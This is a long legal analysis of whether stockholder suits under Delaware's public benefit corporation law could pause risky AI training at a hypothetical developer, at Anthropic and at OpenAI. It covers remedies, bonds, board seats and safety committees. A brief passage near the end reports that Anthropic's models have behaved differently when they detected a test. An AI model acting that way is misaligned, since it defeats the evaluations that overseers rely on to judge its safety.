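Directors have no discretion to break the law, even if it would be profitable. In *Massey Energy* (2011), a case about a coal company whose mine had exploded and killed 29 people, the Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers."

In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Suppose Birch is subject to such a law, and its framework rules out training any model whose dangerous skills the staff cannot test. The general counsel sends the directors a memo saying that the framework rules out the run, and they vote for it anyway because the fine is small. To prove a knowing violation, the stockholder needs the framework, the memo and the vote. Without the memo, the directors would say that they had read the framework differently, and an honest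 mistake about an unclear rule is not a knowing violation.

Unlike section 144, section 365(b) does not mention good faith, so a company could argue that its safe harbor covers an informed and disinterested decision to break the law. The argument should fail because the safe harbor covers decisions about how to balance three interests, and obeying the law is not one of them. Section 361 also makes PBCs subject "in all respects" to the rest of the corporation law, except where the PBC rules differ.

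A charter violation can be even simpler to prove, because the directors' state of mind may not matter. If Birch's charter required a safety committee to approve every training run above a certain size, and the board approved such a run without the committee's vote, a court could hold that the board had no power to do so. She would need little evidence beyond the minutes.

Neither claim is a balancing claim, so the ownership threshold does not apply. But a stockholder could not avoid the threshold by arguing that a reckless training run violates the promise in Birch's charter to develop AI for the good of humanity, because section 365(a) requires directors to balance that promise against the other two interests. A stockholder also could not rely on Birch's voluntary safety policies alone, because a company can usually change its own policies, and breaking one is illegal only if a law or contract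 makes it so.

### Matching the order to the breach

A judge in the Court of Chancery can shape an order to fit the wrong. She can issue a process order, which requires the board to decide again properly, or an outcome order, which settles the matter itself, for example by forbidding the run. The table shows which order would fit each version of the Birch case.

| What the stockholder proves | Balancing claim? | Order that fits | What would end it |
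|---|---|---|---|
| The board never weighed the danger, or never decided | Yes, apart from an oversight claim | No training until the board decides | An informed vote |
| A majority had a conflict | Only if she attacks the balance | No training until disinterested directors decide | Their vote |
| Nobody sensible would have approved | Yes, unless she alleges only waste | No training of this model | New facts, such as a working test |
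| The directors knowingly broke a law or the charter | No | No unlawful training | Compliance, or a change in the law or charter |

So the balancing claim that she could most easily prove leads to the weaker order. If the board didn't consider the public, it can do so and vote again, and the judge has no reason to assume that it would then vote no. An outcome order would fit a decision that no sensible person could approve, because voting again wouldn't fix it, but she is very unlikely to prove that the decision was so unreasonable.

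The order would also have to come early. Before she can seek a preliminary injunction, she must persuade the judge to hear the case quickly. In Delaware, that requires a claim that is at least plausible and a real possibility of irreparable harm. If the judge agrees, she can get documents and question directors under oath within weeks. If he refuses, as Cook did in the MPower case, the 120 days will be over long before a trial. A records request under section 220 could easily use up most of that time, so she probably needs the leaked report.

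### Twenty days at Del Monte

*Del Monte* (2011) shows how a short pause works. A group of investment firms led by KKR had agreed to buy Del Monte Foods for $5.3 billion. The board's adviser, Barclays, wanted to earn more by also lending to the buyers. Without telling the board, it had paired KKR with Vestar, the highest bidder earlier in the year, which removed Del Monte's best chance of a bidding contest. The directors had no such motive, but they agreed to the partnership and later to the loans without getting anything in return.

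Laster, the judge who later decided the Meta case, found that the stockholders would probably prove that the board had acted unreasonably. He thought damages were an inadequate remedy, partly because exculpation and the directors' right to rely on advisers would make them hard to win. The stockholders wanted a delay of 30 to 45 days so that another bidder could come forward. Laster postponed the vote on the deal for only 20 days because Del Monte had already spent 45 days looking for better offers. He also stopped KKR from enforcing the terms that protected its deal, including a $120 million fee if Del Monte chose another buyer.

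Del Monte's stockholders then approved the acquisition and it closed, according to JD Supra's *The Del Monte Decision*. The court had given them a fairer chance at a better price, but it let them decide whether to approve the deal.

A judge in Birch's case could similarly forbid training for 20 days, or until the directors had met, read the safety report and voted. Training suits this kind of order fairly well because engineers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can pause a run and resume it later, whereas a merger is very hard to undo. A faulty board meeting would not justify a far more drastic order to delete a half-trained model.

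But Birch's stockholder would most likely have to show gross negligence, which is harder than what the stockholders before Laster had to show. He was reviewing a sale of the company under enhanced scrutiny, so they had to show only that the directors had probably acted unreasonably.

The delay would also cost more. A plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction must post security, which compensates the defendants if the order turns out to be wrong. The Del Monte defendants asked for about $1.08 billion. Laster set the amount at $1.2 million, 1% of the $120 million fee, because he doubted that another bidder would appear and cost KKR the fee. Birch's loss would be much more certain. Its run costs $25 million a day, so 20 idle days would waste $500 million of computing power unless Birch could use the machines for something else. An investor with $3 million of stock could not come close to affording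 a bond for even a tenth of that. A judge can set a smaller bond, and might do so because the investor is suing for the benefit of others, but the size of the bond could decide the case before anyone argues about safety.

### What C&J Energy rules out

C&J Energy's directors had agreed to combine the company with part of Nabors, another oilfield company. A judge thought they should have looked for other buyers, although he doubted one would appear. He delayed the stockholder vote for 30 days and ordered C&J to seek offers in the meantime. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Mandatory Injunction Issued by Court of Chancery* (2014) notes that the merger agreement prohibited C&J from seeking offers, and that the judge had declared in advance that doing so would not count as a breach.

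The Delaware Supreme Court reversed for several reasons, two of which matter for AI. First, a judge can order a company to take positive action only after finding the facts at trial, or on the basis of undisputed facts.

Birch's stockholder should therefore ask for an order that forbids something, such as "No training until the board has considered the report." The board could end that prohibition by considering the report, much as a company can end the common order that postpones a merger vote by giving stockholders better information. An order to hire outside testers, double the safety staff or invent a better test would require Birch to act, so the stockholder could get it only after a trial or on undisputed facts. Birch might argue that a preliminary injunction should keep things as they are, and that pausing a run already under way changes them. The answer is probably that a pause preserves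 the court's ability to decide, while further training continues to create the thing in dispute, though no Delaware judge has ruled on this.

The second reason is that the judge had taken away the contract rights of an outsider, Nabors, without finding that Nabors had done anything wrong. By contrast, Laster had found that KKR probably took part knowingly in the breach at Del Monte. In the Birch case, a judge could stop the training but probably could not excuse Birch from paying the cloud company for the idle machines. The judge would have more freedom if the cloud company's chief executive had used her seat on Birch's board to push the contract through.

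One of the Supreme Court's reasons for restraint in C&J was that stockholders could protect themselves by voting against the merger. That reason does not apply to Birch, whose stockholders have no vote on a training run. The run may also be over before they can replace directors at the next annual meeting.

### Ford's factory

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) is best known for its statement that a business exists mainly to make profits for its stockholders, but it is also a case about stopping a company from building something. John and Horace Dodge owned a tenth of the company, and Henry Ford owned 58%. The company had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds, but Ford had stopped paying large special dividends so that it could roughly double its plant and build an iron smelter on the River Rouge, near Detroit. He was also cutting the price of a car from $440 to $360.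 He spoke so often about sharing the benefits with workers and the public that the Dodges accused him of turning the business into something close to a charity.

They sued on November 2, 1916. On December 9, three trial judges barred the company from spending its accumulated profits on the smelter until a hearing, which they wanted within sixty days. Within a month, after the defendants went to the Michigan Supreme Court, the order had changed to let the company spend up to $10 million on the smelter during the case, provided that Ford and two other directors guaranteed to repay it if they lost. The hearing did not begin until May 1917.

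The Dodges then won nearly everything in the trial court. Its December 1917 decree ordered a dividend of about $19.3 million, permanently barred the smelter, and forbade the company to increase its fixed assets at all. The Michigan Supreme Court kept the dividend, added interest, and dropped every restriction on the factory. *Kales v. Woodworth* (Simons, 1927), a federal tax case about the dividend, reprints both decrees.

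The trial court had based the bans on a lack of legal authority, not on the wisdom of the plan. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the Dodges' arguments that a state law limited how much capital the company could use and that a carmaker had no power to smelt ore. That left the claim that expansion was bad for stockholders, and the court declined to interfere. "The judges are not business experts," it wrote, adding that companies must often plan for a long future and for expected competition. The court suspected that philanthropy had influenced Ford's decisions, but it still did not stop the building.

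The court did order a dividend, because it could work out what Ford owed from the company's accounts. The company knew its costs, was selling every car it could make, and had enough cash to pay for both the expansion and the dividend.

A Delaware judge does not have to follow *Dodge v. Ford*, an old case from another state about an ordinary corporation whose stockholders thought it too generous to the public. But the court in that case could not predict the value of a car factory, and it is hard to see why a judge would be more confident about an untrained AI model. The timing is also discouraging, because construction of Ford's River Rouge factory had only just begun when the fight over it started, and it continued during the case. Roe (2021) notes that the completed factory had a reputation as the world's largest.

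### An outcome or only a decision?

On nearly every balancing claim a stockholder could realistically win, a court could order Birch's board to make a decision but could not dictate what it decides. The statute doesn't say how much weight each of the three interests gets, so whether the run can proceed has to depend on some other rule, such as a safety law or a charter provision that forbids it. The judge can then enforce that rule without having to decide how dangerous the model is.

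Once the judge orders the board to follow a process, the directors control how long the pause lasts. Birch's board could meet within a week, listen to the safety staff, have its lawyers write careful minutes and approve the run again. The safe harbor would protect this new decision if the directors were informed and had no conflicts. The plaintiff could object that the meeting was a sham, and a judge might keep the order in place if emails showed that the directors had settled the result beforehand. But directors who listened and were not persuaded have done what the law requires.

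The second vote might still come out differently. At the first meeting, the directors may have heard only from people who wanted the model. At the second, they would hear from the people who wrote the report and would know that a judge was likely to read the minutes. They might approve the run with conditions, such as stopping halfway for tests. Four of seven votes would be enough to cancel the run.

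A company may agree in a settlement to some things a judge cannot order. After two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed, its stockholders brought an oversight suit. In the 2021 settlement, Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience and create a program for employees to raise concerns. Birch might accept similar terms, including an outside review before its next large run, to end a damaging case quickly. How much it offered would depend on how much it feared the next hearing, and it would have little reason to offer much if it expected a delay of only 20 days.

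## Could a suit stop risky development at Anthropic?

A suit might interrupt risky work at Anthropic for a few weeks if the plaintiff had unusually good evidence, but it is very unlikely to end the work. A stockholder with $2 million of stock can sue, but winning is much harder because the board includes outsiders and has a safety committee whose records will help its defense. The plaintiff's best argument rests on the company's safety policy, which leaves most decisions about models to the chief executive and one other officer, so in some cases the board may have made no decision for the section 365(b) safe harbor to protect.

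### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, "we are required to balance" the three interests. This is firmer than its older page about its trust, which describes what Delaware law permits. Anthropic closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each on November 20, so a director could hardly argue in court that balancing was optional.

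Anthropic also warns that it may give up profit. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, quotes a letter in which the founders describe holding back their most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." The warning and the delay help the board against two kinds of plaintiff. Investors who bought in the offering and dislike a pause cannot say they were not warned, and a stockholder who claims that the board always chooses money has to explain why Anthropic gave up revenue to hold back the model.

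The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also reads the filing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. He describes the core of the business plan as using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. By telling investors so, the board has already put on record a financial reason to continue development.

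Anthropic concedes in its IPO filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warns that flaws in one model could pass into the next and be hard to find. Federal law requires most of a company's directors to sign such a filing, so Anthropic's directors could not plausibly deny knowing about the general danger. But the warnings do not prove that the board neglected any particular model. A lawyer for the directors would call them evidence that the board understood the risks and chose to proceed.

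Anthropic gave investors one warning that is more useful to a plaintiff. It said a catastrophic incident could cause damages too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A stockholder could cite this to show that a board that ignored the danger to the public had also ignored the danger to her money. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing*, she would then have a complaint about all three interests the board must balance.

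She could bring that complaint in the Court of Chancery. Under section 115 of the corporation law, a charter or bylaw can require claims about directors' duties to be brought in Delaware's courts, but it cannot bar them from those courts. She should not expect damages, because Anthropic's charter probably has an exculpation clause like those of other listed PBCs.

### Seven directors

The LTBT elects a majority of Anthropic's board, but it does not have a free hand in choosing all four of those directors. Ortutay describes how the company fills the seven seats:

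| Seats | Who chooses the directors | The founders' influence |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The LTBT alone | None |
| Three | Stockholders generally | The founders cast 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The LTBT nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent | The founders are likely to control the committee |

The founders' votes come from a single Class F share, which has no economic value. The company's first draft of the filing omitted it, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). If the seven founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the other stockholders. A deadlock among the founders over a dangerous model could therefore give public investors influence over three board seats.

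To overcome the safe harbor on grounds of conflict, a plaintiff would want to show that four of the seven directors had one. The obvious first two are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and chair of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that they own about 245 million and 241 million ordinary shares, counting some stock options. Those holdings were worth roughly $31 billion and $30 billion at the December 4 price. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but a delay that cut the share price by a tenth would still cost each sibling about $600 million of what they plan to keep.

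The law does not treat that as a conflict, because every other stockholder would lose in proportion to their shares. A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, however, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic moved influence away from profit-focused stockholders but left their missions exposed to "superstakeholders," people with large stakes in the companies' future profits. This seems a fair description of the pressure on an AI company's managers, but a balancing suit cannot do much about it.

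The Amodeis' jobs give a plaintiff a slightly stronger argument. An executive whose bonus depended on releasing a model by a certain date would receive something that other stockholders did not. If the Amodeis had such bonuses, the plaintiff could try to show that four directors were conflicted. Besides the Amodeis, she would need the third director whom the founders' votes can elect and the one whose appointment needs the nominating committee's consent. She would argue that the founders' influence would keep both from voting freely against them.

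That argument would probably fail without more evidence. Cook held that a director does not have a conflict merely because an interested party chose her, and the 2025 version of section 144 strongly presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found her independent under the stock exchange's rules. The presumption applies to deals with insiders, but a judge might extend it to this kind of suit, as Cook took its burden of proof from a section 144 case. The plaintiff would need evidence such as a director's business that depended on the founders, or emails showing that the directors were trying to please them, as the special committee at Cloudflare apparently was.

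### A committee of two

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reported that its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings was the lead independent director.

The committee makes it much harder to claim that the board had no system for overseeing safety, the failure for which Blue Bell's directors were sued. It also helps the directors qualify for the safe harbor. If the committee's two members questioned the safety staff and reported to the other five directors, all seven would have a good argument that they were informed. Neither member is an AI researcher, but both may rely on the company's officers.

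The committee also creates records that a stockholder can ask to see under section 220. If the minutes showed that the committee had advised waiting and the full board had voted to proceed without discussing that advice, the plaintiff would have a strong case that the board was uninformed. It would also help her case if the committee met twice a year and never looked at the model in question.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask the chief financial officer what a 90-day delay would cost, to find out whether the company could survive using its own safeguards. A board that took his advice would also have written evidence that it had seriously considered waiting, so a judge would find it very hard to call the decision careless.

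### Who approves a model?

In 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the company's precautions to what its models could do. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran the necessary safeguards. itbb recalls in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article about the policy's history, that critics and employees compared the policy to the ropes that tied Ulysses to his mast.

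The current policy relies much more on judgment. It requires the company to assess the dangers in a Risk Report. As Sharma explains, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans to develop or release models. The board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to risks that other developers create anyway.

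Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that could help an attacker shut down power stations. The two officers decide that its safeguards are good enough, without relying on what rivals might do. Under the policy, they do not need the board's approval. A stockholder asks for the board's papers and finds nothing about the model. Her case would resemble the one against Birch when its chief executive acted alone, because there would be no board decision for the safe harbor to protect.

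The company would answer that the directors adopted the policy, knew that it left these decisions to the officers, and supervised them through the safety committee. Delaware boards routinely delegate important decisions, so a judge would probably accept that answer for a modest update to an existing model. It is less convincing for a model far more dangerous than any the directors had in mind when they adopted the policy. A judge might then order a short pause so that the board could consider the model.

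If the officers relied on the argument about rivals, the plaintiff would face a different problem, because Anthropic requires its most careful process for that argument. Once the board and the trustees have read and approved the Risk Report, a stockholder could hardly call the directors uninformed unless the report had misled them. A judge would also notice that the trustees, who have no financial stake, had agreed, although their approval does not count as a decision by directors.

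If the officers went ahead without the approvals, they would be breaking company policy, not the charter, so that alone would not make the release invalid. It would still be excellent evidence in a suit, because the board had not considered a kind of case that Anthropic itself had decided needed the board's attention.

### The safety policy as evidence

In an amended filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold covers observed or expected acceleration, and Anthropic based its finding on its overall pace and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

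A stockholder would certainly quote this, because it comes from the company itself and concerns future models, which a court would have to stop before the company built them. If the board then approved a training run without discussing how faster research might outpace the company's safeguards, she could show that the directors had ignored a danger Anthropic had already told investors about. Her case would be much stronger than one that relied on outside critics.

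The announcement is weaker evidence that a decision was irrational. It shows that the company looked for a problem and reported it before current models had shown it, which is what careful directors would want. The policy also leaves the officers to judge the risk and choose the precautions in such a case, with no automatic halt. To show that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have gone ahead, the plaintiff would have to explain why those precautions were hopeless, and she would probably face experts who thought they were adequate.

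She might instead challenge the policy change. Replacing a commitment to pause with case-by-case judgment affects all three interests, so it was arguably a balancing decision. If the minutes showed that the directors had discussed only keeping up with competitors, she would have a claim. But the company adopted the current approach before it listed, so investors who first bought in the offering could not challenge it in a derivative suit. It is also unclear what a court would order, since it could not easily make the company keep a voluntary policy that the board no longer wanted.

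A published commitment has more force when a law makes it binding, as California's 2025 law does for safety frameworks. But being bound also gives Anthropic's lawyers a reason to word its framework more cautiously than they would a voluntary policy.

Gadinis thinks monitoring is the weakest part of Anthropic's system. The company admits that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that it does not monitor all the ways customers use them. It also warns that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis points out that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did.

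These gaps would mostly help the directors in court, because nobody can give them a test result that does not exist, and a stockholder cannot find in the records a danger that the company failed to notice. But directors who know that a model may behave well only because it detects a test should ask how reliable a clean result is before accepting it. If the minutes show that nobody asked, the stockholder has something specific to plead.

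### What would a pause cost Anthropic?

A judge considering a preliminary injunction would weigh its cost to the company. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Mowshowitz quotes, and it cannot cancel most of the contracts. Spread evenly, that is about $120 million to $180 million a day. If an injunction stopped a training run that used a fifth of the machines, and they sat idle for 20 days, Anthropic would waste roughly $500 million to $700 million.

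The company's lawyers would offer a figure like that when they asked the plaintiff to post security, and it would be far more than a holder of $2 million in stock could afford. She could reasonably reply that Anthropic could probably switch the machines to serving customers during a short pause, since Mowshowitz expects it to need even more computing power than it has ordered. The main harm would then be losing time to competitors, which is harder to put a number on.

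A short pause would not threaten the company's survival either. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the offering brought in roughly $90 billion more. A judge who heard that a 20-day pause would be ruinous might reasonably ask how the company could withstand its own six-week delay.

### The trust as an alternative to a suit

Anthropic's page on the trust describes the PBC form as a baseline and the LTBT as the way to handle extreme events, so Anthropic did not design its structure around stockholder suits. The trustees can, for example, ensure that managers have incentives to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than try to be first to market. Unlike a judge, they can act without a breach or a plaintiff, and they can ask for any explanation they want before deciding whether to keep a director.

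That is a good argument for having the trust, but it does not make the trust a reliable way to stop risky development. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions for the directors and may not be able to remove a majority of them. As the table of seats shows, if the trust replaced its three directors with opponents of a training run, they would still need a fourth vote. The trust cannot replace the seventh director without the consent of the nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Listed companies normally need independent directors on that committee, but according to The Standard, the company is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules.

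Outside stockholders have almost no way to make the trustees act. Sharma reports that to enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. At the December 4 price, that stake would cost roughly $100 billion, about 50,000 times what a balancing suit requires, and nobody who first bought in the offering could qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share also have enforcement rights. For an ordinary investor worried about a reckless launch, section 367 is much more accessible.

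Morley and colleagues, the company's outside lawyers, give another reason to expect few confrontations. They explain that the founders believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Directors who share this belief can sincerely defend almost any launch as good for the public. They may be right, but because the belief so consistently favors speed, a judge would find it difficult to tell whether they weighed the public's interest honestly or used it to justify a choice that suited the company.

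Some critics worry about the opposite problem, guardians who are too willing to override investors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, addresses this problem (Fortune, 2026). When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 the brand announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever arranged for sales to continue through a local business, and the independent board sued Unilever. Fortune counts only three companies that have given such guardians power over investors: one that failed spectacularly, one that has already melted down once, and Anthropic.

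If the directors chosen by the LTBT stopped a profitable model, Anthropic's investors might sue. The safe harbor would protect the directors if they had considered the cost to stockholders, and the investors could not easily vote them out. The more likely danger is that employees and founders with billions of dollars at stake would push back until the directors gave in. A balancing suit could not prevent that unless the pressure left evidence of a conflict of interest or a sham vote.

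The founders' influence is supposed to end eventually, but no date is set. According to International Business Times, if the company that holds the Class F share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so stockholders will need longer to replace a board they think is reckless. A suit may be the only quick way to challenge it.

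## Could a suit stop risky development at OpenAI?

A stockholder suit almost certainly could not stop risky development at OpenAI while the company is unlisted, unless a court treats one unusual clause in its charter as separate from the balancing duty. Plaintiffs in a balancing suit must own at least 2% of the stock, and the few holders that large either control OpenAI already or profit from its growth. The unusual clause requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests when making safety decisions. If a breach of that clause is not a balancing claim, the owner of a single share could sue over it today. No court has ruled on the clause.

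### The mission-only rule

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group PBC. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on conditions. In a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) recorded that the PBC's charter requires its board "to consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues and bars directors from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same condition.

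Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff and public-interest lawyers, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the rule is in Article III of the charter, which also states the public benefit. The PBC cannot amend that article without the Foundation's written approval.

The rule removes two of the three interests that directors must balance under section 365(a). It is meant to remove the stockholders' financial interest. Removing the interests of "those materially affected" matters less, because everyone OpenAI affects is part of humanity, but a director could still accept harm to a few hospitals to benefit everyone else.

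The rule does not require caution, because a director may sincerely believe that a quick release benefits humanity. She can probably also consider revenue if she treats it as a way to fund the mission, much as Meta's directors may spend money on safety if they expect it to profit stockholders. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty to something as broad as humanity can bind anyone.

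OpenAI also has not published its view of what counts as a safety or security issue. A vote on whether a model's safeguards are good enough surely qualifies, but a vote to spend $3 billion on computing power for the next model may not if the company treats it as a budget decision. The memorandum extends the rule to everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does. Because that committee oversees "model development and deployment", a plaintiff could argue that the rule covers training too.

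Alongside its mission, OpenAI has a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter, which is separate from its corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This is the nearest thing OpenAI has to a written promise to stop development. The attorneys general made the PBC adopt these principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that they would legally bind the company only if they were in the certificate of incorporation, and they are not.

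### Can a charter switch off the balancing duty?

Section 365(a) says directors "shall" balance the three interests, and it makes no exception for charters that provide otherwise. Section 365(c), by contrast, lets a charter change the rule on when a failure to balance counts as bad faith, which suggests the legislature left an exception out of section 365(a) deliberately. Section 361 also gives the PBC rules priority wherever they differ from the rest of the corporation law. In *Sterling v. Mayflower Hotel* (1952), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a charter cannot contradict a statute, and a charter that bans directors from considering two of the three interests appears to contradict section 365(a).

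OpenAI's side would start with section 141(a), which both attorneys general cite in describing the clause. It gives the board authority over the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the corporation law or the charter. But that exception mainly concerns who runs a company, and OpenAI's rule leaves the board in charge while governing what it considers. Section 102(b)(1) is more helpful to OpenAI because it lets a charter define and limit directors' powers in any way not contrary to Delaware law. The Delaware Supreme Court read that section broadly in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020).

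The better argument for the clause is that it is consistent with the balancing duty. The statute sets no weights for the three interests, and it requires the board to balance them in managing the company's "business and affairs", which need not mean weighing all three in every vote. A company that considers only the mission on safety, but also considers stockholders' financial interests on prices, hiring and acquisitions, has arguably struck a balance across the whole business. The safe harbor weakens this argument because it refers to "a decision" that implicates the balance requirement, which suggests that the legislature was thinking of one decision at a time.

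Not For Private Gain assumed in a May 2025 letter that the duty was a default that a certificate of incorporation could modify. The Delaware attorney general then accepted the modification after a review with independent counsel. Neither view binds a judge. On the wording alone, the case against the clause looks slightly stronger, but a judge would probably try to keep a term that two attorneys general had negotiated and every investor could read.

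If the clause were held invalid, cautious directors would be the most exposed. Suppose OpenAI's board held back a model and, as the charter required, did not consider what the delay would cost. Without the clause, those directors would have ignored one of the three interests they must balance and might lose the safe harbor. They could still argue that they relied in good faith on the company's charter, and exculpation would very likely protect them from damages.

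### One share or $25 billion

A stockholder who sued over the mission-only rule would argue that the directors breached the charter by weighing her financial interests against the public's safety. She would say that this claim does not enforce the balancing duty, and a claim for breach of a charter needs no minimum stake. OpenAI could hardly argue both that the rule displaced the balancing duty and that the duty's ownership threshold still protected the company.

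The company's better reply is that the rule is part of the balancing duty, since it appears in the article on public benefit. Section 367 restricts complaints that directors gave too much weight to profit, whatever the plaintiff calls them.

The safe harbor raises the same question, since it covers only decisions "implicating the balance requirement". If the charter has removed balancing from safety decisions, the safe harbor doesn't cover them. OpenAI would answer that a launch is never only a safety decision, because it also involves decisions about price, timing and marketing budget, and the directors still have to balance interests when making those.

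The three ways a court might read the clause lead to quite different suits:

| Reading of the mission-only rule | Stake needed to sue over a breach | Section 365(b) safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces the balancing duty on safety issues | One share | Probably unavailable |
| It is OpenAI's way of striking the balance | 2% while unlisted | Available to informed, disinterested directors |
| It is invalid | No suit over the rule; 2% for a suit over the balance | Available, but doubtful for directors who ignored stockholders' money |

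The middle reading is the easiest for a judge to adopt because it gives effect to both the statute and the charter, but it would make the rule nearly unenforceable. Directors who had discussed little except revenue could neglect the mission and still qualify for the safe harbor, as long as they had also informed themselves about the public and had no conflict of interest.

On the first reading, a plaintiff would have something much easier to prove than an unreasonable balance. Suppose the board's papers for a launch include a slide that puts the cost of a three-month delay at $2 billion. That slide would help the directors at Anthropic, but at OpenAI it would be evidence of a breach, unless the board had used it only to work out what the company could afford to spend on the mission. Company lawyers will understand this, so the slide may be presented at a different meeting.

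Section 365(c) would not help the directors here either, because it excuses only a failure to balance. A director who knew the rule and ignored it might have acted in bad faith and might owe damages. This could make it easier to show that asking the board to sue would be futile. But damages would require a loss to the company, perhaps from a serious accident. The most likely injunction would still only make the directors vote again, this time without considering the money.

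### Who owns 2% of OpenAI

After the reorganization, Microsoft held 27% of the PBC and the Foundation 26%, with employees and other investors owning the rest, according to Fortune (2026). Both stakes have probably shrunk since then, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the Foundation would own about 22.3% if all of that money bought new shares. By the same calculation, Microsoft would own about 23%, unless it bought more. At that valuation, 2% was worth $17 billion.

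SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had put far more than that into OpenAI by then. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use, committed about $30 billion to the same round, for a stake of roughly 3.5%. Current and former employees may together own enough to sue, but a great many of them would have to join.

| Holder | Likely motive |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Can appoint and remove directors, so it has little use for a suit |
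| Microsoft | Sells OpenAI computing power and uses its research |
| SoftBank | Wants the stock to rise |
| Nvidia | Sells the chips that a pause would leave idle |
| Employees, as a group | Some know the risks well, but the company is their employer or holds much of their wealth |

Microsoft has an especially strong reason not to sue for a pause. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI contracted in the 2025 deal to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, and Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until somebody verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence. Microsoft is more likely to object to a halt than to seek one, and the mission-only rule is the directors' best defense if it objects.

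The Foundation has its own conflict of interest because it owns a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that takes effect if the PBC's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed where the public might need caution. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be on both sides of any suit the Foundation brought.

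Outside investors' one other option is to remove directors. Holders of two-thirds of the PBC's stock can do this, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. As long as the Foundation owns about 22%, removing a director it supports would take roughly 86% of the remaining shares.

A listing, which OpenAI's finance chief has told employees to expect in 2027 or sooner, would bring the $2 million threshold for balancing suits into effect. If claims under the mission-only rule need only one share, a listing would change little for them. So the dispute over how to classify these claims matters far more now than it will after a listing.

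A prospectus would also give plaintiffs more information about the board. Not For Private Gain reports that six of the PBC's nine directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has invested in companies that supply OpenAI or work with it. Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo run businesses that sell products built on its models, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-center fund. If the sums were large enough, a plaintiff could plausibly argue that each of these four gains from a launch in ways that other stockholders do not. She would need a fifth director for a majority, and the remaining two run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are only customers of OpenAI. A judge is unlikely to think that either would risk a catastrophe to get a better product for their company.

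### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the PBC. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor Zico Kolter, has no seat on the PBC's board but may attend all its meetings and receives whatever its directors receive on safety. Under the California memorandum, the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety decisions.

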